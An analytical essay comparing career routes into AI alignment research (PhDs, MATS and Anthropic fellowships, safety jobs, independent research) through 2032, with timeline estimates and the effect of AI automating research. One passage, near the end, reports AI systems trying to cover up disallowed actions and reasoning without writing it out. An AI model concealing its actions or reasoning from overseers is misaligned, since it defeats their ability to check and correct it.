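People disagree much more about whether a job teaches someone to set direction. The MATS staff member said most of the technical mentors whom the programme's critics respect believe people can learn strategy and research taste at work. A critic who hires for Lightcone, a nonprofit, agreed that this is often possible but thought many good researchers don't know what matters most for the field, so an engineer who learns from them would learn to do good research on whatever the team already does. The critic also thought that because large organisations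 have the most money and the most jobs to fill, they push training programmes to produce "line-worker talent".

To a MATS mentor in the same exchange, most of the projects at a recent poster session seemed shallow. The mentor blamed incentives as well as the short programme. A finished project helps fellows' careers more than time spent thinking, even when their mentors want them to think. The mentor had begun choosing people who would be happy to think for three months without producing anything an employer could easily assess. PhD students have the same incentive to publish, but over several years they have a better chance of both thinking and publishing.

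In the same exchange, the staff member and the Lightcone critic disagreed about whether MATS fellows were getting better or worse. The staff member said that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently risen. The critic thought the median fellow had become a worse contributor to the field, and claimed that half of the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. The 2026 analysis supports neither trend, since mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts. But ratings from different mentors aren't directly comparable, and a mentor who wants a good programmer won't mark someone down for knowing little about strategy.

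Jobs differ in how much practice they give at choosing research problems. An engineer whose manager assigns every experiment gets little. One who can propose a project, defend it and see it fail gets much the same practice as a PhD student, probably with more computing power. An applicant can ask who chose the team's last three projects and whether any of its current leads joined as engineers. If the manager chose all three and every lead arrived with a doctorate, someone who wants to lead research may learn more from a PhD.

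### Independent research

An independent researcher can choose any topic without having to please a supervisor, manager or reviewer. That freedom is most valuable for theoretical work that no existing group does. One person without a technical background who considered MATS found it very hard to get a mentor who would let them spend the time thinking about intelligence instead of testing a specific hypothesis. Independent research may be one of the few options for someone in that position.

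Independent researchers have nobody responsible for telling them that an idea is bad. Without the quick judgements that Gleave values in a supervisor, they may need months to find out. They can ask other researchers for comments, but those people have their own projects, and a beginner doesn't yet know many of them. In MATS's 2024 survey, 63% of respondents had met a collaborator through the programme. One described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said these connections had made a huge difference.

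The other problem with independent research is money, because researchers usually live on short grants. If each grant lasts a year and the chance of getting the next one is 70%, someone who starts with one grant has a 24% chance of staying funded for five years. Independent researchers also spend part of each year applying for grants, and may avoid projects that won't produce results before the next deadline. Another alumnus in the survey had tried living on short-term grants and found it too stressful to continue.

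This insecurity matters less if transformative AI is likely to come soon. If the chance that it hasn't arrived halves every three years, there is a 60% chance that it arrives before the fifth year begins, so money guaranteed for that year is worth much less. An experienced researcher with a good idea and a year's funding could reasonably start immediately, but a beginner with the same timelines still needs a mentor.

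Independent research is also often a fallback. Almost all of the 16 fellows who described their plans at the end of the 2024 extension wanted to join an existing safety organisation, as their first or second choice. A third of those who replied five months later were working independently. Some probably preferred it, but others were still looking for a job. Wehner calls independent research very risky and says most people struggle with it.

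### The routes side by side

In the table, the PhD is American and the job is on a safety team. The figures for training programmes come from those run by MATS and Anthropic, which are among the most competitive.

| | PhD | Training programme | Job | Independent research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from application deadline to start | About 9 months | About 3 months (Anthropic) or 4.5 months (MATS) | Varies by employer | Depends on the grant |
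| Time until useful research | Often the second year or later | Often 4–12 months, including any extension | Some within months, though learning the basics can take 2 years | Very variable |
| Income | Fees and a stipend, usually for about 5 years | About $18,000 plus housing and meals (MATS) or $65,000 (Anthropic) | A salary | Grants or savings |
| Odds of entry | About 10% at British doctoral centres; varies widely elsewhere | 5.7% at MATS in summer 2026 | Low for beginners at frontier labs | Anyone can start, but few can get funding |
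| Mentorship | Often an hour every week or two | At least an hour a week, plus a research manager | Frequent contact with a manager and team | None by default |
| Choice of topic | Wide if the supervisor allows it | Within a mentor's agenda | Narrow at first | Almost unlimited |
| Security | About 5 years, if the professor's grants last | 3–4 months, then 6–12 more for many MATS fellows | No fixed end, but the employer can dismiss them | Often a year or less |
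| What often follows | A research job, sometimes before graduation | A safety job for perhaps 80%; over 35% of Anthropic fellows join the company | A more senior role | A job, a PhD or another grant |

No route is best on every measure. Training programmes get people doing useful work quickly, but they are short and very hard to get into. A PhD is slow but funds the longest period of self-directed research. A good job on a safety team offers early output and security to those who can get one, and its main drawback is that they can't choose their own problems. Independent research looks worst for most beginners.

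MATS's stipend and maximum computing budget come to about $60,000 for 12 weeks, excluding housing, staff and mentors. That is far less than the full cost of supporting a PhD student for five years, but it is more than $20,000 a month.

### Combining the routes

People don't have to choose one route for good. Bilal Chughtai wrote *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* in late 2024, largely for people who had just finished a programme such as MATS. Many had no concrete plans, safety jobs were hard to get, and money for independent research had become much harder to find. For them, applying was a low-effort way to keep the option of a PhD open.

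Chughtai thought that for most people a PhD, even outside the top universities, was better than independent research. It offers about as much freedom, and adds a supervisor, collaborators, some computing power and a more reliable income. He applied after a training programme and about a year of safety work. He was unsure when he applied and for much of the next year, but received several good offers and gradually became more enthusiastic.

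A rough calculation shows when applying for a PhD is worth the time. Suppose applying takes two weeks, and the applicant has a 30% chance of a good offer and a 30% chance of wanting to accept it. They would then accept an offer 9% of the time. To justify the two weeks, the PhD would have to be worth at least 22 weeks of work more to them than their next-best plan in those cases. That is a low bar for someone who would otherwise be unemployed or living on uncertain grants. For someone with a good job who would accept an offer only 3% of the time, the PhD would have to be worth about 15 months more.

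The timing also works fairly well. Someone who finishes MATS in April 2027 and stays for a 12-month extension could apply for PhDs in December 2027, with a reference from their mentor and perhaps a paper. They would finish the extension around April 2028 and start the degree that September. Without the extension, they would have to fill nearly a year and a half between MATS and the PhD.

People can also combine a PhD with a training programme or a job. MATS's summer programmes run from June to August, when many PhD students have no classes. One respondent to the 2024 survey had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. Another was about to pause their PhD to join an alignment team at Anthropic. Johannes Treutlein attended MATS in 2022, started a PhD at Berkeley and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. Such moves can have drawbacks.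 One alumnus said that leaving for a while to do unrelated research had slightly affected their relationship with their supervisor.

The length of PhD funding supports the commenter's claim that it is the easiest research funding to get. A student may receive five years of income after one round of applications, while an independent researcher might need five successful grant applications to get the same. But a university must first admit the student, and recent cuts to admissions have made that less likely. The funding is also worth less if it ties the student to a professor's unrelated project.

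Wehner adds a counterfactual argument for the PhD. A safety organisation that loses one applicant will probably hire someone else who cares about safety. A PhD place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in safety, so a student who takes it and works on alignment may add a researcher to the field. The argument is weaker for a group that already specialises in alignment, where the next applicant probably wants to work on it too.

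### Two careers to 2032

Ana and Tom are both 22 and finish their computer science degrees in December 2026. Ana has two papers and applies for PhDs. Tom applies to Anthropic's fellowship before the 18 October deadline for its January cohort. USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California's engineering school, advertised the fellowship to students in this position.

Ana takes a temporary job outside AI safety until September 2027, then starts a five-year PhD. She spends most of the first two years taking courses and learning to do research, and produces nothing useful for alignment. In the last three years she produces as much useful research as a full-time researcher would, and she graduates in August 2032.

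Tom gets into the fellowship and for four months is half as productive as a full-time researcher. Anthropic doesn't hire him, which is the more common outcome. He spends four months looking for work and joins a safety nonprofit in September 2027. He works at half productivity for two years while he learns the job, then at full productivity for three. He has produced nearly 1.2 years' worth of research by the time Ana starts to contribute, and about 4.2 years' worth by August 2032.

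If transformative AI arrives in the summer of 2029, Tom clearly made the better choice. If it takes longer, the result depends on how much more productive Ana is than Tom after 2032. With a half-life of three years from January 2027, she would have to be about 1.7 times as productive as him for the rest of their careers to make up for her slower start. With a half-life of 14 years, 1.07 times would be enough. If the PhD turns Ana into a research lead while Tom remains a contributor, she could easily be 1.07 times as productive as him, and might be 1.7 times as productive.

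The example favours Tom, because most applicants don't get into such a programme. If he had been rejected and spent two years as an ordinary software engineer before joining the nonprofit, he, like Ana, would have produced no alignment research before September 2029. He would then have spent two years at half productivity, and by August 2032 he would have done two years' worth of research to her three. His engineering experience might shorten the period at half productivity, but he would no longer have a clear lead.

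Both of them can change plans partway through. Tom could apply for PhDs in December 2027, with a reference from his Anthropic mentor, and start in September 2028 if the nonprofit gives him no chance to choose his own projects. Ana could spend the summer of 2029 at MATS and take a leave of absence if a lab offers her a job. By then they will both know whether AI systems have begun to do most of the research.

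## Where a doctorate is required, and how professors expand the field

If Ana and Tom applied for the same alignment job in 2032, and employers still hired as they did in 2026, the research each had done would probably count for more than Ana's degree. Few AI safety employers require a PhD. Universities normally require one for professors, who can train other researchers for decades. But becoming a professor takes so long that most of this benefit depends on transformative AI arriving after the late 2030s.

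### Companies and nonprofits

Engineering jobs rarely require a doctorate. Anthropic asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, an advert online in January 2026, and tells candidates that they don't need "education credentials". The job combines engineering with research and pays $315,000–340,000. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) has the same minimum, plus three years of experience in software or machine learning.

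Requirements for research scientists vary, even within one company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* listed a "PhD or equivalent experience in research" among the qualifications that would make someone a good fit. A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* named no degree for a similar job and gave competitive programming and maths contests as examples of a strong technical record.

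Google DeepMind's adverts vary even more. *Research Scientist, Multimodal Alignment, Safety, and Fairness* requires a PhD and a strong publication record, while *Research Scientist, Alignment* accepts equivalent practical experience instead. *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) requires only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, but applicants must also have worked in a frontier AI research and development environment. Tom could meet that condition after a few years in the right job, but Ana might not unless she had taken a leave of absence to work at a lab.

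These adverts support Wehner's claim in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* that machine learning and AI safety are "very non-credentialist". Wehner adds that a PhD could still help someone rise higher in some organisations. The adverts give only minimum requirements, so a lab that accepts people without PhDs may still hire mostly people who have them. As Gleave observed, most research leads at industry labs seem to have a PhD.

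There is also some evidence from nonprofits. For its *Survey results* (2025), 80,000 Hours asked 38 people who run organisations working on AI risk about hiring. They most often recommended gaining skills through BlueDot's short courses, followed by fellowships such as Talos, MATS and ERA. No degree was on the list. This is weak evidence against PhDs, since someone asked how applicants can improve may think of things that take a few months. But if these leaders regarded a doctorate as the normal way into their organisations, some would probably have mentioned it.

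### Government institutes

Chughtai argued in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* that government agencies care much more about credentials than small start-ups do, because large organisations often can't judge technical ability without an academic signal. This is plausible in general, but the two best-known government AI institutes are exceptions.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI systems for the American government. When it advertised for a research scientist in 2026, it wrote that "Education cannot be used to qualify for this position." Applicants instead needed a year of specialised experience at a senior level, including writing high-quality, peer-reviewed research. For the higher of two grades, they also had to have designed and led research on evaluating AI. CAISI also ruled out education as a qualification when it advertised for a member of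 technical staff, and it didn't ask for publications.

CAISI classified both posts as information technology jobs, so other federal research posts may have different rules. A doctorate could also help indirectly, because PhD students normally write peer-reviewed papers, while an engineer's excellent work may never have been seen outside the company. CAISI counts unpaid experience, so a student's research could probably qualify even though the degree can't.

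Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) names no degree in *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advert with a June 2026 deadline. Applicants need a record of good work, which can be publications, blog posts or other public contributions. Research scientists must also have good "research taste", the skill for which Gleave recommends a PhD. UK AISI tests for such skills itself, with a technical assessment and a research interview.

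That probably explains most of the disagreement between Wehner and Chughtai. AI researchers at an institute can read an applicant's papers and ask hard questions about them, but a ministry with no such staff has to rely more on degrees. Some public research bodies fall in between. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has advertised a national security research post that requires a PhD or equivalent professional experience. Wehner also thinks a doctorate gives people more credibility in AI governance, where an adviser often has to persuade officials who can't assess the research themselves.

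### Visas

For some people, the strongest practical reason to do a PhD is that it lets them live in a country with many AI safety jobs. One commenter on Chughtai's guide recommended American higher education especially to people who are junior or have an unusual work history. The commenter added that a PhD funded by someone else is far cheaper than almost every other way to get long-term permission to work in the United States.

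Anthropic sponsors visas and retains an immigration lawyer, but warns that it can't sponsor visas successfully for every role and candidate. UK AISI encourages applicants of any nationality, though it strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorism security check. The Turing Institute post requires eligibility for a higher level of clearance, and a doctorate doesn't exempt applicants from that requirement.

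The visa argument can easily outweigh the harm from delay. Suppose a student would do half as much alignment research as a worker during a PhD, but only a quarter as much without the visa, because they would have to take an unrelated job at home and do research in their spare time. The PhD then increases their output immediately, so the break-even multiplier is below one whatever their timelines.

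A master's degree also lets someone enter the country as a student, and it is shorter than a doctorate, though students more often have to pay for it themselves. Immigration rules can change before a student who starts in 2027 graduates. Someone whose main reason for a PhD is the visa should compare it with a master's and with jobs in other countries, and check what each visa allows them to do after the course ends.

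### From student to supervisor

The field-capacity argument for funding PhDs depends on professors. Field capacity is the number of people and institutions able to do, supervise and judge safety research over the long run. A graduate who becomes a professor takes on PhD students, some of whom later supervise students of their own. Professors also review conference papers, advise governments without needing a company's permission, and teach undergraduates who might otherwise never consider alignment.

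Some of this can happen quickly. Maksym Andriushchenko finished a PhD in machine learning at EPFL, a Swiss university, in 2024, according to his MATS mentor profile. He now leads an AI safety and alignment group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, mentors MATS fellows, and leads a chapter of the International AI Safety Report, which advises governments. Most graduates take longer to reach this point, and many never do.

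The table gives three possible schedules for someone who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 and later supervises a PhD student. The European schedule assumes that the person already has a master's and that each PhD takes three and a half years. On the fast American schedule, each PhD takes five years, and the graduate immediately becomes a professor with a student ready to start. On the slower American schedule, each PhD takes the median 5.7 years, and the graduate does a two-year postdoc (a temporary research job after the PhD), becomes a professor, and then needs a year to recruit a student. The last two rows use the constant-chance model, starting in January 2027.

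| | Fast European route | Fast American route | Slower American route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes PhD | Spring 2031 | Summer 2032 | May 2033 |
| Starts a research group | Autumn 2032 | Autumn 2032 | Autumn 2035 |
| First student starts | Autumn 2032 | Autumn 2032 | Autumn 2036 |
| First student graduates | Spring 2036 | Summer 2037 | May 2042 |
| Chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, with a half-life of 3 years | 12% | 9% | 3% |
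| The same, with a half-life of 14 years | 63% | 59% | 47% |

A new professor can teach and review papers from the first term, and students often produce useful research from their second year, which is around 2034 on the fast American route. But a professor's distinctive benefit is training researchers who can work independently, and almost none of them will graduate before the late 2030s.

The value of that supply therefore depends heavily on timelines. Suppose Ana takes the fast American route and one of her students graduates every year from 2037. Ignoring retirement, she can expect about 12 graduates before transformative AI arrives if the half-life is 14 years, but only about 0.4 if it is three years. This benefit deserves almost no weight on Kokotajlo's timelines but serious consideration on Erdil's.

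Even Erdil should discount it, because Ana may never become a professor. If she has a one-in-ten chance, the expected number of graduates falls from 12 to 1.2. Universities also have a limited number of faculty posts, so her appointment would mainly change who holds one. Her appointment would still add an alignment supervisor if the department would otherwise have hired someone in computer graphics, but it would add very little if the next candidate was also an alignment researcher.

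### How many academics already work on safety

No census of safety academics exists, and estimates depend heavily on whom they include. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community*, a directory it recommends to students looking for a supervisor, had 64 faculty members in November 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* had 58 names a year earlier. Nineteen people are on both, so the lists contain 103 people in total.

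That overlap gives a rough idea of how many professors the lists miss. If the lists were independent samples of the same group, the group would have about 195 members (64 × 58 / 19). The true number could be higher, because well-known professors are more likely to be on both lists. But the lists also include people who do little alignment research or may no longer take students. The Future of Life Institute's directory includes a law professor and a lecturer at an observatory. Samuel Bowman is on both lists, although his alignment group at New York University closed in 2024, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025).

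That analysis counts full-time equivalents rather than professors. It estimates that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in September 2025. Roughly a fifth of them, 126, were in about 15 university groups, which averaged about eight people each. A commenter from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said that the estimate of ten for that centre should be about 18. The commenter also thought the analysis missed several Chinese groups and many academics who do safety research without calling it that.

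*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives a much broader count, using keywords and a language model to find conference papers on AI safety or ethics. It found 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors, and classified 2,874 of them as purely about safety. The author count far overstates the number of safety academics, because it includes people who work on ethics, people in industry and anyone who contributed to even one paper.

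For a student choosing a supervisor, the most useful estimate is probably 100 to 200 plausible names, though far fewer have both a real interest in alignment and a free place in a given year. If 100 professors each took one new alignment student a year, they would take on fewer people each year than MATS invited to its programme in summer 2026 alone. But the PhD students would stay for about five years, and some would become supervisors.

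### Whether capacity can wait

Critics of this argument point out that if transformative AI is 20 years away, there is plenty of time to train professors later. Ana could work at a safety nonprofit until 2030 and start a PhD then if AI progress has slowed. This would let her contribute immediately in case AI comes soon, and would probably make her a better applicant.

How much the delay matters depends on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose again that one of Ana's students graduates each year, starting in 2037 if she begins her own PhD in 2027 and in 2040 if she begins in 2030. If transformative AI arrives at the start of 2060, the delay leaves her with 20 graduates instead of 23, which is a small loss. She has five instead of eight if it arrives at the start of 2045, and none instead of three if it arrives at the start of 2040.

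So the critics are right about very long timelines but not about arrival in the late 2030s or early 2040s, because the professor would then have just enough time to train researchers by starting now. With a half-life of 14 years, the chance that AI arrives between the summer of 2037 and the start of 2045 is about 18%. Averaged over all arrival dates, waiting three years reduces the expected number of graduates by only about 14%. Waiting therefore seems worthwhile if Ana would spend those years on useful work, but not if she would spend them in a job unrelated to safety.

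Defenders of PhDs reply that nobody can create experienced supervisors on demand. If a government decided in 2035 that it needed 500 more alignment professors, students who started PhDs that year would not be ready to lead groups until the 2040s. This is true of new professors, but existing ones can switch to alignment much faster.

In July 2025, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and chose 60. The fund had £27 million available, or at most £450,000 per project on average. Grantees include the economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, who are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Amii (2026), a Canadian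 AI institute, reported that two of its established researchers were also funded.

These announcements came seven months after the launch, whereas a new professor's first student graduates about a decade after the professor starts a PhD. If a professor who received one of these grants took on an alignment student in autumn 2026, that student could graduate in 2031, before Ana does. The number of applications suggests that many more academics would work on alignment if somebody paid them, although some applicants may have relabelled their existing research.

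A professor from another field, such as an economist, who joins alignment for one grant may leave when it ends, and may not know enough about alignment to advise a student on which problems matter. Someone also has to recruit these professors. Arkose, a nonprofit, held one-on-one calls with experienced machine learning researchers from December 2023 to June 2025 to help them move into safety, and then closed. One commenter on *Arkose is closing* thought Arkose had been doing a good job and knew of no other organisation that filled the same role.

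Professors who move into alignment also need people to do the research, and in a university those people are mostly PhD students and postdocs. A grant that brings Bergemann or Morris into the field therefore gives funders a reason to support more PhDs. These PhDs are easier to justify than ones that are useful only if the student becomes a professor, because a supervisor is already in place and the student can contribute before graduating.

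Defenders also argue that a field which prepares only for short timelines will be badly placed if they turn out to be wrong. If every promising researcher joined a frontier lab or a three-month programme in 2027, the field could have few independent supervisors left in 2037. People who had skipped the PhD would also struggle to become professors then, however good their research was. They conclude that some people should train for long timelines even if most of the field expects short ones.

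But university groups still had 126 people working on technical safety in the 2025 headcount, compared with 90 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined, though both totals are probably too low. If the field kept growing at the analysis's estimated rate of 21% a year, it would have about 5,900 technical researchers by 2037. A group of eight, which made up 1.3% of the field in 2025, would then make up 0.14%. Rapid growth would make good supervisors more useful, as Lawsen suggested, but each additional professor would also add a smaller share of the field's researchers.

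Expanding the field's capacity to supervise is therefore a good reason to fund a modest number of PhDs, especially for students who want to be professors, have a realistic chance of becoming one, and think transformative AI is likely more than ten years away. It is a weak reason to fund students who plan to join a frontier lab after graduating. They may still be able to check research that AI systems produce, but they would add few supervisors to the field.

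## What research training is worth if AI systems do the research

The calculations so far assume that a graduate who becomes twice as productive stays that way until transformative AI arrives. That may be wrong, because AI systems can take over parts of research long before then. Someone who spends 2027 to 2032 learning to write research code, run experiments and analyse data could graduate before any catastrophe happens and still find that employers no longer pay people to do those things.

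### Two years of work or three days

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a research scientist at Anthropic, originated diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. In his August 2025 MIT talk, *Advice for a (young) investigator*, he described an outcome that researchers should try hard to avoid. Someone works extremely hard for two years and makes a big advance, but AI models improve so much in that time that a person who waited two years to start could have done the same project in three days.

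Sohl-Dickstein therefore recommends targeted projects in fairly large collaborations, which can finish quickly. He admits that this discourages open-ended exploration, and he finds that "horrifying" but probably right. He also recommends projects that gain from better models. For this he relies on "The Bitter Lesson", in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods designed by hand. People spent whole careers at top universities designing features for image classifiers, until larger models trained on more data made that work irrelevant. Foundational datasets, experiments that are hard to repeat, and questions that later researchers adopt as standard should last longer.

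The figures of two years and three days are only illustrative, but Sohl-Dickstein's forecasts have held up. At MIT he thought it quite likely that models would solve open problems in theoretical mathematics within about six months. When he gave the talk again at Stanford in June 2026, models had been solving problems left open by the mathematician Paul Erdős for about seven months, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026). They had therefore started roughly three months after the MIT talk. The length of software tasks models could complete had also grown about tenfold in less than a year, faster than he had predicted.

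His comparison leaves out how useful a result is before a better one replaces it. Anthropic published a method that needed less preparation only 17 months after Pan's LatentQA paper. But by then other researchers had built on the paper, and they would have had less to start from if Pan had waited for a better model.

Sohl-Dickstein wrote the talk after a conversation with a graduate student who expected AGI in about three years, but who later talked about finishing a PhD in a couple of years, doing a postdoc and then looking at faculty jobs. Sohl-Dickstein thinks that people who believe in a transformation when they discuss it over beers should also plan their lives around it. That is a fair criticism if the student had no other plan. But with a half-life of three years, there is a 63% chance that AGI hasn't arrived after two years and a 40% chance after four, so finishing the degree was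 probably sensible and thinking about a postdoc wasn't absurd.

Sohl-Dickstein's talk still encourages people to do science. He told his audience that they had immense leverage, because small choices made early in a period of exponential growth can have huge consequences. Two scientists proposed a standard for email around 1980, and now anyone can email anyone else. Nobody proposed one for chat messages until a decade later, and people still can't send them between rival apps. He wants scientists to study AI models themselves, and considers safety research a small field where many basic questions are still open. The claim about leverage is mostly encouragement, since very few early choices turn out like the email standard. The advice to study the models is better supported, because understanding a disruptive technology makes it easier to avoid bad outcomes, and researchers can look directly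 inside a model.

### What AI systems do in AI research

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when a student who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 would be in their first year.

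AI systems are much better at some research tasks than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November. Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its research and development work that Claude leads, and puts it at about a quarter (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

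METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide margin of error. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

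This kind of automation will probably reach universities more slowly. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, more than MATS lets a fellow spend on computing in a month. Khandelwal and colleagues found that most of the academics they surveyed had no cloud budget. A PhD student may therefore be learning to do by hand what people at a frontier lab already delegate to AI.

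### The skills that become more valuable

Sohl-Dickstein's own work suggests that choosing questions and judging results remain work for people. In 2025 he compared Claude to a graduate student who was incompetent in many ways and brilliant in others. By June 2026, 虎嗅网 reports, he considered it extremely good at execution but still clearly lacking in research intuition and judgement. He had almost stopped writing code and rarely read any. He would give Claude a high-level question, look at the plots it produced, and decide what to do next.

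AI changes the value of research training by speeding up some parts of research more than others. Suppose execution (coding, running experiments, making plots) takes 80% of a project's time and judgement (choosing the question and checking the answer) takes 20%. If AI makes execution ten times faster, the project takes 28% of the original time, and judgement takes up most of that.

| | Share of time spent on judgement | Output of someone twice as fast at execution | Output of someone twice as fast at judgement |
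|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20% | 1.67 times | 1.11 times |
| AI makes execution ten times faster | 71% | 1.17 times | 1.56 times |

In this example, a degree loses most of its value if it mainly teaches execution and gains value if it teaches judgement. Even so, an advantage of 1.56 meets the break-even multiplier for a half-life of ten years but not three years.

The 80/20 split is invented, and speed isn't the only thing that matters. Choosing a problem that is twice as important doubles the value of the work, however long it takes. But easier execution can make choosing less important, because a researcher with ten ideas can try all ten. That works when experiments need few resources and give clear results, such as testing whether a new lie detector beats an earlier one on the same data. It works badly when results are ambiguous. An experiment on today's models may provide little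 evidence about whether the detector would work on a model that conceals its aims, and somebody has to decide whether the difference between the models matters.

Sohl-Dickstein thinks researchers choosing projects should be very suspicious of believing they have a new conceptual insight, because success almost always comes from execution. If AI does the execution, researchers lose that advantage. Another of his tests becomes more useful. If everyone who hears about a project agrees that it is a good idea, he assumes that perhaps ten other people are already doing it, and AI agents could make that number much larger.

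Checking results matters more in alignment than in most fields, because a developer can't accept an AI system's claim that AI systems are safe without verifying it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Someone who checks an experiment run by such a system has to look for errors that may be hidden on purpose, as well as ordinary bugs.

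### The case that people still need deep expertise

Phillip Isola, who runs an AI lab at MIT, thinks this is one of the most exciting times to begin a PhD. In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026), he answers ten worries that come up among his students. Some answers are arguments, and others are mainly encouragement.

Isola thinks becoming an expert in a subject will take roughly as long as it used to, because the human brain is the limiting factor, though new tools may make it slightly faster. This is plausible, but he offers no data. If training still takes five years while the time until AI does most research shrinks, a PhD becomes harder to justify. The case for a PhD therefore also depends on Isola's claim that people will want humans who deeply understand each piece of the puzzle, even if machines become smarter than them.

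Isola's best argument is that PhD students can adapt if their plans stop making sense in a few years. Their job is to find the frontier of knowledge, and if the frontier moves, they can move too. This is an advantage over a job in which a manager assigns the projects, though a much smaller one for students tied to a particular grant.

He also says that people who work in public "arguably" have more leverage over the future than those who work in secret. He doesn't defend this at length, and it is hard to settle because frontier labs have taken up ideas from student papers, but an employee can sometimes change how a lab trains its next model. A stronger, related answer is that even if an AI will do a student's work better next year, reaching that point may still require the student's work now.

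Isola's remaining points are meant to encourage students. He tells them that they can take pride in models that draw on their research, that they are as well placed as anyone to adapt, and that doing a PhD "for the love of the game" is reason enough. That may be true for a student, but it gives no reason to expect better alignment research. He is also writing for people just starting a PhD, so he doesn't compare it with a training programme or a job.

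Many proposals for managing AI's risks keep humans "in the loop" to approve or correct what the system does. *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* (Jonathan Chu, 2026) argues that society needs experts for this role, because if people stop doing doctorates, the humans in the loop will fall further and further behind the research frontier. They then won't be able to exercise their own judgement or correct the AI's mistakes.

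This is a good argument for having experts, and it applies directly to alignment. It doesn't show that experts need a five-year degree, since the UK AI Security Institute doesn't require one when it hires people to judge frontier models. Chu predicts that governments and companies will come to value trustworthy experts very highly, but that doesn't follow from society needing them, because society may need something that no one pays for. Chu also cites research in which AI-generated reviews of papers outperformed the best human peer reviews, so judgement could be automated too. If AI reviewers keep improving, human experts will matter most where people have a reason not to trust the AI reviewer.

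Mathematics students are hearing blunter advice, to leave graduate school now because "math is solved". In Proofs and Prompts' *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), the mathematics professors Thomas Koberda and Alex Kontorovich discuss a future in which AI may surpass people at essentially every technical task, though Kontorovich still expects people to earn a living from mathematics. Like Isola and Chu, he defends a role for human expertise, but that role might not require as many PhDs as universities award now.

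### What students already leave to AI

If people still need deep expertise, it matters whether doctoral students are still acquiring it. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, to check the dissertation abstracts of about 226,000 people who earned STEM PhDs at American universities between 2019 and May 2026. They also tested a random sample of complete dissertations, which confirmed that AI writing in the abstract is a good sign of AI writing in the rest. To see what jobs the graduates took, they matched them to LinkedIn profiles.

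Gross and colleagues found no AI writing in dissertations from before 2023, which suggests that the detector they used gives few false positives. They found it in 29% of dissertations from 2026, more often among students from non-English-speaking countries and at lower-ranked programmes. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI, so probably more than four in five of those with AI writing did not disclose it.

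They also compared graduates of the same programme and year. Those with AI writing in their dissertations were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry, especially if they came from the United States. Gross and colleagues worry that students who delegate writing lose some of their training, because writing is often when researchers discover that their logic or methods don't work. Sohl-Dickstein also argues that "writing is thinking", so he advises students to get feedback from AI but not to let it write the first draft.

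The link with careers is weak evidence for this. Students who already plan to work in industry may care less about their dissertation and use AI to finish it. Many of the best research jobs in alignment are at companies, so moving to industry doesn't reliably indicate weak training. People can also think hard about a result before asking a model to describe it. Gross and colleagues themselves used Claude to draft parts of their discussion, then heavily revised the text.

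The figures may also understate what is coming. A typical 2026 graduate started around 2020 and learned most of their research skills before AI could do much of the work. Someone who starts in 2027 will have capable agents from the first week. Students may also be using AI for more than writing. *Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing* (2026) surveyed 83 people writing theses for professional graduate degrees. It found that 62% of those who used AI had used it to develop research questions or claims, while only 34% described it as a tool that wrote for them. These weren't PhD students, and getting suggestions from AI isn't the same as letting it choose. But a student who always accepts the suggested question gets little practice at choosing questions, which is the skill that would make the degree worthwhile.

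### Whether a PhD is the quickest way to learn judgement

Gleave's case for learning judgement from a mentor depends partly on experiments being slow. If agents shortened a typical test from six months to a week, someone working alone could test about 50 ideas a year and learn from the results instead of from a mentor's predictions. That speedup seems plausible for some experiments on small open-weight models, but much less so for research that needs long training runs or for a student who can't afford many agents.

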